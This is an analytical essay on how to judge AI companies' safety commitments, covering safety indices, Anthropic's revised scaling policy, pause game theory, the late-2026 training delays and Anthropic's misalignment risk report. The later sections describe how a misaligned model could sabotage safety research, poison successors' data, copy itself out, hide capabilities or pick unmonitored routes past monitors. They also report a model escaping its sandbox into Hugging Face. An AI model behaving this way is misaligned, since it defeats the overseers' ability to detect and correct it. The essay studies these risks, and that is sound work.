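The most generous rule gives the right score here only because the company follows good practice on all six indicators where it is silent. If it also hid its 12 failures, that rule would give it 100%, and so would leaving out the silent indicators. Counting silence as failure, as Wang and colleagues did, would still give 40%. The best argument for this strict rule is that a company can raise its score by publishing evidence of good practice but not by hiding its failures.

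The strict rule is harshest on weight security, where secrecy is most reasonable. Wang and colleagues accept that describing how a company protects its weights may weaken the protection, but reply that at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure must be possible. That is a fair answer, but the eleven zeros still aren't evidence that eleven companies left their weights unguarded.

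A scorer can avoid much of the problem by publishing three numbers instead of one. For the imaginary company, 40% of promises would be shown to be met, 40% shown to be unmet and 20% unknown. Wang and colleagues published a reason for every mark, so a reader could rework their results this way by separating the cases where they found no evidence from those where the evidence fell short.

### The AI Safety Index

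The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from safety testing to whistleblower protection. The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June, including press reports, and sent the companies a survey to fill gaps in what they had published. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied.

Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and each decided how to weight the indicators within an area. The Institute then averaged the grades for each area, and averaged the six area scores to get an overall score. One area, existential safety, covers preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

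| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The Institute's text and table differ on two points. In the text, OpenAI has a C+ overall, and the best grade for existential safety appears to be a C-. The grades above come from the table, which fits the scores better. The Institute seems to round down. A C+ starts at 2.3, so a score of 2.28 gets a C. If the Institute rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+, and only Mistral would fail. The scores are more informative than the letters, especially for a company near a grade boundary.

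### Did the leading companies have "no explicit safety strategy"?

The reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". The Institute published the evidence it gave them, so readers can check this finding.

One of the four indicators for existential safety is called "Existential Safety Strategy". It covers a good deal more than alignment:

- **Alignment and control.** A company should have a detailed research agenda that is "highly likely" to solve the core problems very soon. It should be able to show that it would detect misaligned systems and stop them from escaping human control, and have a procedure for serious warning signs.
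- **The transition to AGI.** It should state when it would halt development or deployment, and how it will build strong enough defences against hackers, including those working for states, before it builds critically dangerous systems.
- **Life after AGI.** It should explain how it would govern such systems, keep insiders from using them to seize political power, and spread the benefits if AI causes mass unemployment.

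The staff also looked for a numerical limit on the risk that alignment or control would fail, and found none at any of the nine companies. In the press release for the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) quotes one reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as looking for proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million.

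For each of the three leaders, the staff wrote that they found no explicit strategy "that explains how they will ensure AGI control or alignment". But directly below, they call OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* "its strategy" and describe Google DeepMind's two lines of defence as its strategy for misalignment. They also list Anthropic's research agenda, including a proposal by its researcher Sam Bowman to combine continuous testing with overlapping safeguards. Under another indicator, they record that OpenAI has a public plan for monitoring its internal coding agents.

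So the leading companies did have published strategies, and the finding is wrong if taken literally. They lacked a convincing explanation of how those strategies would keep AGI under control. That narrower criticism is well supported, since OpenAI itself concedes that its hope of using AI to align later AI is unproven. The reviewers' short phrase omits the qualification that makes the staff's finding defensible.

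The grades don't settle the matter, because each one also covers the other three indicators. On the reviewers' scale, a D means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans and an F means no credible strategy, so the leaders' grades would fit the narrower criticism. But a reviewer could have found that a company had no credible strategy and still given it a D for its research. The Future of Life Institute attributes the leaders' advantage to their research record and their support for outside researchers. Its staff counted 46 relevant research publications by Anthropic since 2023, 40 by Google DeepMind, 28 by OpenAI and nine by Meta.

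The indicator's definition also disadvantages companies that spread a plan over several documents. The staff mentioned safety frameworks only briefly under this heading, because the reviewers graded them in a separate area, and documents that mainly advise governments or other companies didn't count. The evidence also predates OpenAI's safety case guidelines, published in September, and the current version of Anthropic's policy.

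Graded scores also have trouble with companies that don't publish their plans, as Z.ai's case shows. The company told the Institute that it had an internal strategy but had not published it. It also said it logged everything its staff did with its models and analysed the logs for abnormal activity, including unexpected actions by the AI. The reviewers could read these answers, but they could not read the strategy or verify the monitoring. Z.ai got an F for existential safety. That grade is reasonable as a judgment of what the company has published, but it is weak evidence of how well Z.ai controls its models.

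### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined only safety frameworks, but in more depth. For SaferAI, a French non-profit specialising in risk management, they rated twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on standards from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement with each of the 780 scores.

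The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides which are acceptable, what safeguards it will use, and who makes and checks the decisions. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a score of 0% in an earlier round of the ratings meant a framework didn't mention a practice, and 100% meant the company had implemented it in an exemplary way.

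Anthropic scored highest (34%) and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. That figure is useful because it separates what companies could promise now from what no company in the industry has yet promised.

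Copying each other's best practices would help companies most with governance, where the best practices together would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. For example, most companies scored zero for having a senior executive dedicated to managing risk, while Anthropic scored 75%. Copying would help less with deciding which risks are acceptable, where the combined best practices would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

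The ratings support the narrower criticism of the leaders' strategies. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against loss of control were far less developed than other safeguards, with companies typically describing open research directions instead, and that most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody had yet identified. A framework with precise rules for biological weapons could therefore miss a new form of misalignment.

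These scores are from December 2025, and several companies have revised their frameworks since. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may not follow its written commitments, that they assessed whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. They conclude that the frameworks are currently more useful to companies managing their own risk than to outsiders holding them to account.

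### Disputes over the scores

Anthropic got 80% from Wang and colleagues, a C+ in the AI Safety Index and 34% from SaferAI. It ranked at or near the top each time, so the differences between its scores mostly reflect how demanding each standard is. Showing some public evidence for a vague promise is much easier than matching the written procedures of a nuclear operator. It makes sense to compare two companies on the same scale, but not one company's percentages across different scales.

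Weights can change how companies rank even on a single scale. Wang and colleagues gave every indicator equal weight, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counted for more than twice as much as model-weight security, with three. Google scored 77% and Microsoft 73%. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, Microsoft moves ahead, with 74% to Google's 72%. In the AI Safety Index, existential safety makes up a sixth of the overall score. If it made up half, Anthropic would drop from a C+ to a C. None of these weightings is wrong, but a reader who cares mostly about alignment should look at the grade for that area before the overall one.

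Critics can also question the scorers' motives. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The Institute started a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and low grades strengthen the case for new laws. In its defence, it left the grading to outside experts and published the evidence they used, so anyone who suspects bias can grade the companies again. But it kept the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether one severe reviewer lowered an average.

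Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Institute's approach penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models, and can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models keeps a few companies from deciding in private what is safe. The complaint about penalties has some force for indicators about controlling how people use a model, because a company can do little about that after publishing the weights. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised at Seoul, since Meta wrote one while it was still releasing open models. The Institute's staff also recorded one benefit of open weights, which is that they give outside researchers deep access.

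The Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and cited the growing number of replies. More than half the companies replied, but xAI, which had replied in earlier years, did not. A company can also answer the survey without changing its safety practices.

Scores can have a worse effect if they discourage companies from making promises. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause, but the Institute grades companies against absolute standards, so those that never promised much still score badly. A simple percentage of promises kept can reward companies for promising little. A company that keeps 15 of 20 promises scores 75%, while one that makes two easy promises and keeps both scores 100%. Anyone who publishes such percentages should therefore also publish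 how many promises each company made and how demanding they were.

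## When a company changes or drops a promise

A company can keep a clean record by changing a promise before it falls due. Scores rarely catch this, because scorers usually mark a company against the promises that stand on the day. But some revisions are sensible, since a plan written for the chatbots of 2023 may suit the AI agents of 2026 badly. Anyone can judge a revision in five steps:

1. Put the old and new texts side by side, including the footnotes and definitions, because a company can weaken a promise by redefining one word in it.
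2. Date the change against the event that would have triggered the promise. A change made the week before that event deserves more suspicion than one made years ahead.
3. Decide whether the new text is weaker, by looking for something the company could not do under the old text but can do now.
4. Read the company's reason, and ask whether it was already true when the company made the promise.
5. See what the company put in place of the old promise, and whether outsiders could tell if it broke the new one.

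Anthropic makes the first step fairly easy. Its board has to approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to log the differences. But the company writes the log itself. In the entry for version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic introduces the update as "more flexible and nuanced". Further down, it explains that a model able to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Instead, Anthropic would do more tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster.

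### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. If its models were about to become too capable for its safeguards, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", in a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi).

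According to GovAI, Anthropic's original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a case where a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help defend against it.

Version 2.0 made this escape clause much wider. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and make a serious case to the US government for regulation. A merely careless rival could therefore release Anthropic from its promise after October 2024, but probably not before.

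| Version | What Anthropic promised | When it could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | In an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The same, with a narrower security standard | The same |
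| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay in two situations that depend on competitors | In all other situations, if it publishes its reasons |

The change of May 2025 is small enough to illustrate all five steps. On 14 May Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The new text was weaker because it no longer required Anthropic to be able to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. Sophisticated insiders were staff who had or could obtain lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. The timing was also poor, because eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

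Anthropic had a better case for changing the requirement than for waiting until a release depended on it. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, has said that staff disagreed about whether the standard covered these insiders, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. But Anthropic did not replace the requirement with anything comparable, and it could have settled the question much earlier.

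In Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the general promise to pause and the stricter safety levels it had reserved for more capable future models. It also dropped its promise to produce an "affirmative case", explaining how it had reduced the risks, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Security strong enough to stop theft by states became a recommendation for the whole industry. In exchange, Anthropic added Risk Reports, its roadmap and the promise to try to match rivals' better safeguards. It kept its existing safeguards.

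Anthropic made the change not long before the event that would have triggered the promise. It was already struggling to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a research threshold, and in November it reported meeting an automated research threshold derived from the highest one in the old policy. By then the old policy would probably have required protection against theft by states. Anthropic had conceded in February that one company alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards at the higher levels. Without the revision, it would therefore probably have had to pause or invoke the escape clause within nine months.

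### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky's first argument is that the promise didn't bind rivals. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would overtake it, and it would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. He had never thought that companies' safety policies should make responsible developers slow down while others raced ahead.

Karnofsky also argues that the thresholds discouraged honest findings. Declaring that a model had crossed one could have meant a pause of months or years for Anthropic, so its staff were under pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself. The evidence was unclear enough for that pressure to influence their judgment. In biology, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the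 risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Karnofsky's remaining complaint is about priorities. The policy did help Anthropic make its models harder to jailbreak, an ambitious but achievable goal that required many departments to cooperate. Security against state attackers was so far from achievable that it gave staff little to work towards. They could try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope that the deadline never came. Karnofsky also worries that concentrating on preventing the theft of model weights drew effort away from ordinary security.

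The argument about honest findings is the most persuasive, and later events fit it. Anthropic announced that it had crossed the research threshold after doing so no longer meant a general pause. This doesn't prove the argument, because Anthropic's models had also improved a great deal since February. The announcement also shows what the company gave up, because the same admission might have stopped its work before the change.

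The argument about rivals is weak on the fourth step. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 and wrote an escape clause because it foresaw the problem. Karnofsky himself attributes the revision mainly to flaws in the original design, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer promise. His case is a good reason to change the policy, but it doesn't excuse Anthropic for letting people rely on the old one.

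### The charge of broken faith

thezvi thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises, and still holds that it broke them. In his view people made decisions because of those promises, and the company has made future agreements between AI companies and governments harder to reach. He adds that anger at broken commitments was the only thing that enforced them, so Anthropic can't fairly treat the anger as a reason to make fewer.

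Oliver Habryka, a critic whom thezvi quotes at length, thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants the company held to account. He reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied publicly that the conditions were "very clear" and that the person obviously hadn't read it.

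Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, alleges that Anthropic and its staff used the promises to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict laws. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied publicly and agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He also agreed that he and many colleagues had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, which he called poor judgement. He disputed the claim about laws because he had expected voluntary rules to make similar legislation more likely. He also thought critics had taken Hubinger's reply out of context.

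Others at Anthropic conceded less. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn". But Billy Perrigo wrote in Time that the old policy had "categorically barred" Anthropic from training models above a certain level without adequate safeguards. The wording of the successive versions of the policy settles several of these disputes.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
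|---|---|---|
| Anthropic promised to pause (thezvi, Habryka) | Correct | Version 1.0 contains the words "we commit to pause" |
| The old policy was a categorical bar (Perrigo) | Too strong | It always had an escape clause, and a wide one from October 2024 |
| Version 3.0 is not a U-turn (Kaplan) | Hard to defend | The policy had been "a public commitment not to train or deploy" without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic removed those words |
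| Anthropic will now cross dangerous thresholds first (thezvi) | Mostly correct | It may do so in a close race, but promises to delay if it is clearly ahead |
| Only statements of intent remain (thezvi) | Too strong | Anthropic still uses "we commit" for its governance measures and "we will" for existing safeguards, though it can revise these too |

A reader should also look for the same promise in other documents. Anthropic also made a pause commitment at Seoul, yet version 3.0 lets it go ahead with a model that poses significant risks, partly on the ground that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. This may not be a breach, because the Seoul text allows changes that a company explains, but it is a retreat from what the signatories seemed to promise.

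GovAI's researchers disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They think that if Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise and later used the escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer Anthropic's actual choice to drop the promise openly and give outsiders new ways to see what it is doing.

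They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because the old promise made doing so more damaging to the company's reputation, and a report admitting to high risk won't cause as much alarm as a pause. They are less worried than some critics, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also argue that a company that blames competition for such a change should push harder for laws that bind everyone. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Amodei wrote in 2026 that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation", modelled on the rules for aircraft.

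### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

GovAI also feared that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The timing only weakly supports this concern, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed their wording in 2025, before Anthropic dropped its promise.

Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company could continue developing a model only if its risk was "high" or lower after safeguards. If the risk was still "critical", development had to wait until safeguards lowered it. The April 2025 version requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards, so the company can resume work earlier than before.

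OpenAI's competitor clause, also new in 2025, is more careful than Anthropic's was. It applies only after a rival has released a risky system, which outsiders can usually see. Anthropic's old clause could apply when a rival was about to pass a threshold, which might happen without outsiders knowing. OpenAI must also announce any change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

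Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model came close to a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment or take other precautions, so even then it had not committed to pausing. The competitor clause it added in February 2025 is looser than OpenAI's because it doesn't specify what would trigger the clause or require Google DeepMind to announce that it had used it.

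Meta's framework of February 2025 had no explicit competitor clause, but the word "uniquely" in its definition of critical risk had a similar effect. If a rival had already released a model that enabled the same catastrophe, Meta's model would no longer be unique, and its promise to stop wouldn't apply. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also criticised Meta for weakening a promise to pause. Meta replaced its February 2025 framework two months after Anthropic's revision. The timing fits GovAI's fear but doesn't show that Meta was following Anthropic.

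### Why a careful company might not stop alone

Companies defend these clauses with a collective-action argument. They say each company would be safer if all of them held back, but none gains by holding back alone. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are close to building a model that neither can yet make safe. The invented figures below give the chance of a catastrophe.

| | Birch pauses | Birch carries on |
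|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses | 2% | 15% |
| Alder carries on | 15% | 12% |

If Birch carries on, pausing Alder's work raises the danger from 12% to 15%, because Birch then leads without a careful rival to learn from or keep up with. But if Birch pauses, Alder can cut the danger from 15% to 2% by pausing too. Alder should therefore do whatever Birch does, even if Alder cares only about safety.

The argument depends on the gap between 12% and 15%. If Alder could reduce the danger to 9% by pausing alone, it should pause whatever Birch did. A pause might have that effect if Birch felt less hurried without a competitor, or if it alarmed governments into acting. GovAI thinks a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible warning. Karnofsky thinks that, in the current political climate, people would have dismissed it as alarmism and rivals would have seen an opportunity. Nobody has good evidence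 either way. Anthropic wrote only that pausing alone "could result in a world that is less safe", and it was describing a situation that had not yet arisen.

Another risk is that every company thinks it is the careful one. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defends Anthropic with his own figures. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and only 60% when another company does, stopping alone is a bad bet. The arithmetic is sound, but Birch's managers could make the same calculation with the names reversed. Both companies would then carry on at 12% when they could have had 2%.

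Agreement is even harder when a company could win most of the market by carrying on while its rival pauses. It may then prefer to carry on even if it knows the rival has paused. In that case the two companies need some penalty for cheating, which they can't easily create by themselves.

### "We will if they will"

A conditional commitment is the natural answer to the collective-action problem, because a company that promises to hold back only if its rivals do does not risk stopping alone. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' level of safety is one example.

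A promise to pause only after a rival does needs careful wording. If Alder promises to pause once Birch has paused, and Birch promises to pause once Alder has, both can keep their promises without ever pausing. They need a common starting signal, such as a date on which both stop if an outside body confirms that both have signed. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Sam Altman raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting in September, but discussing a pause doesn't commit any company to one.

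Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also changed what the company does when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if a rival was careless. Now, as GovAI points out, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead. The two arrangements might produce similar results if Anthropic had full information. When it doesn't, it can now go ahead where the old rule required it to wait. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information, so this reversal is probably the most important change in the new version.

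With the figures above, if Alder cares only about safety, it should pause when it thinks there is more than about a 19% chance that Birch is really pausing. The threshold is this low because a joint pause does a lot of good, while pausing alone by mistake does only a little harm. Anthropic asks for "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor, which is more than this reasoning requires unless a lone pause would be very harmful or very expensive.

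More rivals make the condition harder to meet. Suppose Alder has five rivals that decide independently, and the pause fails if any one of them cheats. If each is 80% likely to comply, there is a 33% chance that all five will, and Alder should still pause. If each is only 60% likely to comply, the chance falls to 8%, and Alder should carry on. A modest loss of trust in each company can change the decision, so conditional commitments are worth little unless somebody can verify that companies are keeping them.

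Releases are the easiest to verify, since customers notice when a new model appears. A pause in training is much harder to confirm. Outsiders may see that a data centre is busy, but not whether its chips are training a new model, improving an old one or answering customers' questions. A company that wants its rivals to match a pause in training therefore has to let somebody inspect its data centres.

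### The delays of November 2026

Anthropic's critics expected it to stop holding back once it no longer had to. In April, thezvi wrote that if the company ever paused for an extended period in a way that was "importantly costly", he would publicly admit he had been wrong. On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both published statements about work they had delayed or paused.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that the company had decided the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had reached. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei also said he could extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

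News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson described a six-week delay to a release, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, wrote of training, which is closer to what Amodei wrote, since the paragraph where he announces the six weeks mentions only pretraining. Starting pretraining later will presumably delay the next model's release too, but that is different from holding back a finished model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, confirms that models already on sale were unaffected.

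OpenAI didn't announce a new delay that day. The September pause that Altman and Brockman mentioned had covered both the training and the evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. Pausing evaluations could improve safety because the tests themselves had become dangerous. An OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing.

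| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What it held back | Pretraining of its next model | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| When | November 2026 to January 2027 | September 2026 |
| How long | At least six weeks | Not stated |
| Internal use | A 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones | No new waiting period |
| Models already on sale | Unaffected | No change announced |
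| Who decided | Anthropic | OpenAI |

OpenAI's pauses are a poor test of voluntary restraint because the company was responding to trouble. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it slowed its training in August after a model escaped its sandbox. By September, its framework's rule about halting development at the Critical level also applied. Anthropic's delay is a better test because Amodei presented it as a choice, not something the policy required.

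Six weeks is a short time to improve the alignment of a new generation of models, but Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimates that they are also rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so six weeks would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The delay is a real concession if Anthropic would otherwise have started in November.

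Outsiders can't be sure that it would have. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on their later training, as it might have done anyway. Someone replies that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Rojas reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to alignment and related work. A transfer on that scale gives up more than a change of schedule does, and is harder to fake in front of colleagues.

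The cost to shareholders is less clear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, eleven days after the company's stock market debut. Investors may have thought that the company could wait without much harm, or that a reputation for caution would attract customers. Either way, the rise weakens the claim that any company that slows down alone will suffer for it. But one day's trading after a six-week delay is weak evidence of what would happen after a year-long pause.

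The delay is therefore evidence against the most cynical prediction, that Anthropic would never slow down unless forced to. It doesn't clearly meet Zvi Mowshowitz's test of an extended and costly pause. His later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, which fits the record better than either trust or cynicism.

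January will be more informative. Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic would have had to keep waiting until it met a required standard, except in an extreme emergency. Now it will wait until its leaders are satisfied, unless one of its promises about competitors applies. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but only its leaders can know what they believe. If they resume pretraining in January, they could publish the security and alignment standard they required and the evidence that they met it.

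## Who can check the claims from inside

Anyone can read and score an alignment plan, but most of its claims can be checked only by people with access to training runs, monitoring logs or unreleased models. If Anthropic resumes pretraining in January, for example, its staff will know how far it met its own standard, and everyone else will depend on what it publishes. The people with access include outside reviewers, assessors working on the company's premises, directors, trustees and employees. How useful they are as checkers depends on what they can see, how independent they are, what they may publish and whether they can stop anything.

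### An argument made of numbered claims

Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026 covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, explains how Anthropic builds its case on misalignment.

Anthropic starts with eight ways a misaligned model could help bring about a catastrophe. Inside the company, the model could deliberately do poor safety research, sabotage particular safety projects, hide flaws in code for a later model to exploit, or poison the data that trains its successors. It could also copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own computers. At other organisations, it could undermine another AI developer's research or a major government's decisions.

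Anthropic then defends eight numbered claims. The first six concern accidental misalignment that does harm by one of these routes. Claim 7 is that the list of routes is good enough, and Claim 8 is that there is little risk of somebody deliberately misaligning a model.

For accidental misalignment, Anthropic roughly multiplies together the chance that the misalignment exists, the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm if nothing stopped it, and the chance that the safeguards fail. It considers three kinds of misalignment.

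| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Would it lead to catastrophe? | Would safeguards fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High chance, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Low, combined with the next column (Claim 4) | – | Low (Claim 5) |

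The middle row depends almost entirely on Claim 3. Suppose, with invented figures, that the three chances are 1%, 50% and 40%, which multiply to a risk of 0.2%. If the first chance is really 10%, the risk is 2%, and Anthropic doesn't express much confidence that its safeguards would offset the increase.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four arguments. Its earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no misalignment of this kind. Models it deliberately trained to be misaligned behaved badly in ways that were easy to notice. It thinks a model is highly unlikely to behave well throughout training and badly only after deployment. It also believes its alignment tests work on models that recognise when they are being tested.

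The argument from earlier models is only as good as Anthropic's ability to notice misalignment in them. It therefore relies on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (the ability to intentionally undermine the company's oversight). Several other claims also rely on Claim 1. If it is false, a clean record could mean either that the models are aligned or that they are good at hiding misalignment.

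Anthropic says it became less confident in its argument based on deliberately misaligned models after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face. It also acknowledges that a model holding back effort on safety research is inherently hard to catch, and that when it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving its model Mythos 5 during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic now rates the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February.

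Of the plan's claims, somebody with access could test Claim 5 most directly. Anthropic argues that a model bent on harm would probably try several times, that many of the attempts would happen where monitors are watching, that the monitors would notice at least one, and that staff would then step in. Suppose monitors cover 80% of a model's work and catch half of the harmful actions they cover. They would catch a single attempt 40% of the time, and at least one of five attempts 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). If they cover only 20% of the work, the chance of catching at least one of five falls to 41%. If the model always chooses a route that nobody monitors, extra attempts don't make detection more likely. An outsider can't find out what the coverage is.

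Risk Reports can also reveal failures that outsiders would not have discovered. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that, for eleven months, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that staff were heavily using a model the company had no plans to release.

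Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first, because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it didn't have to. But he adds the condition that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst. Only someone who has seen more than the public version can check this.

### External review at Anthropic

In an external review, people whom a company doesn't employ assess its claims. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must obtain one when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the public version omits too much.

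The next Risk Report may be the first to need such a review, since Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold. But the rule applies to individual models, and the announcement was based on the company's overall rate of progress, so Anthropic could argue that the rule doesn't apply yet.

The Trust could settle the matter by requesting an external review. Since version 3.2, of April 2026, it can request one for all or part of any Risk Report, even if the usual conditions aren't met. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and must brief the Trust regularly. However, the review can be private, so the Trust might learn the result without the public learning it.

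Reviewers have to know how tests of AI models can mislead. They and their managers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic also says reviewers shouldn't come from teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with AI companies. That condition may be the hardest to satisfy, because few people learn this work outside such teams.

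Once chosen, reviewers see everything in a report except what Anthropic must remove for legal reasons, although Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers. They judge the reasoning and the redactions, and say whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements with the company. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

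These reviewers see the report late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it first, and then it goes to the board and the Trust. Anthropic sends it to the reviewers within a week of that and asks for public comments within 30 days. A reviewer can embarrass the company, but the people who decide whether a model goes ahead have usually done so by then. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier and describes the practice as an experiment.

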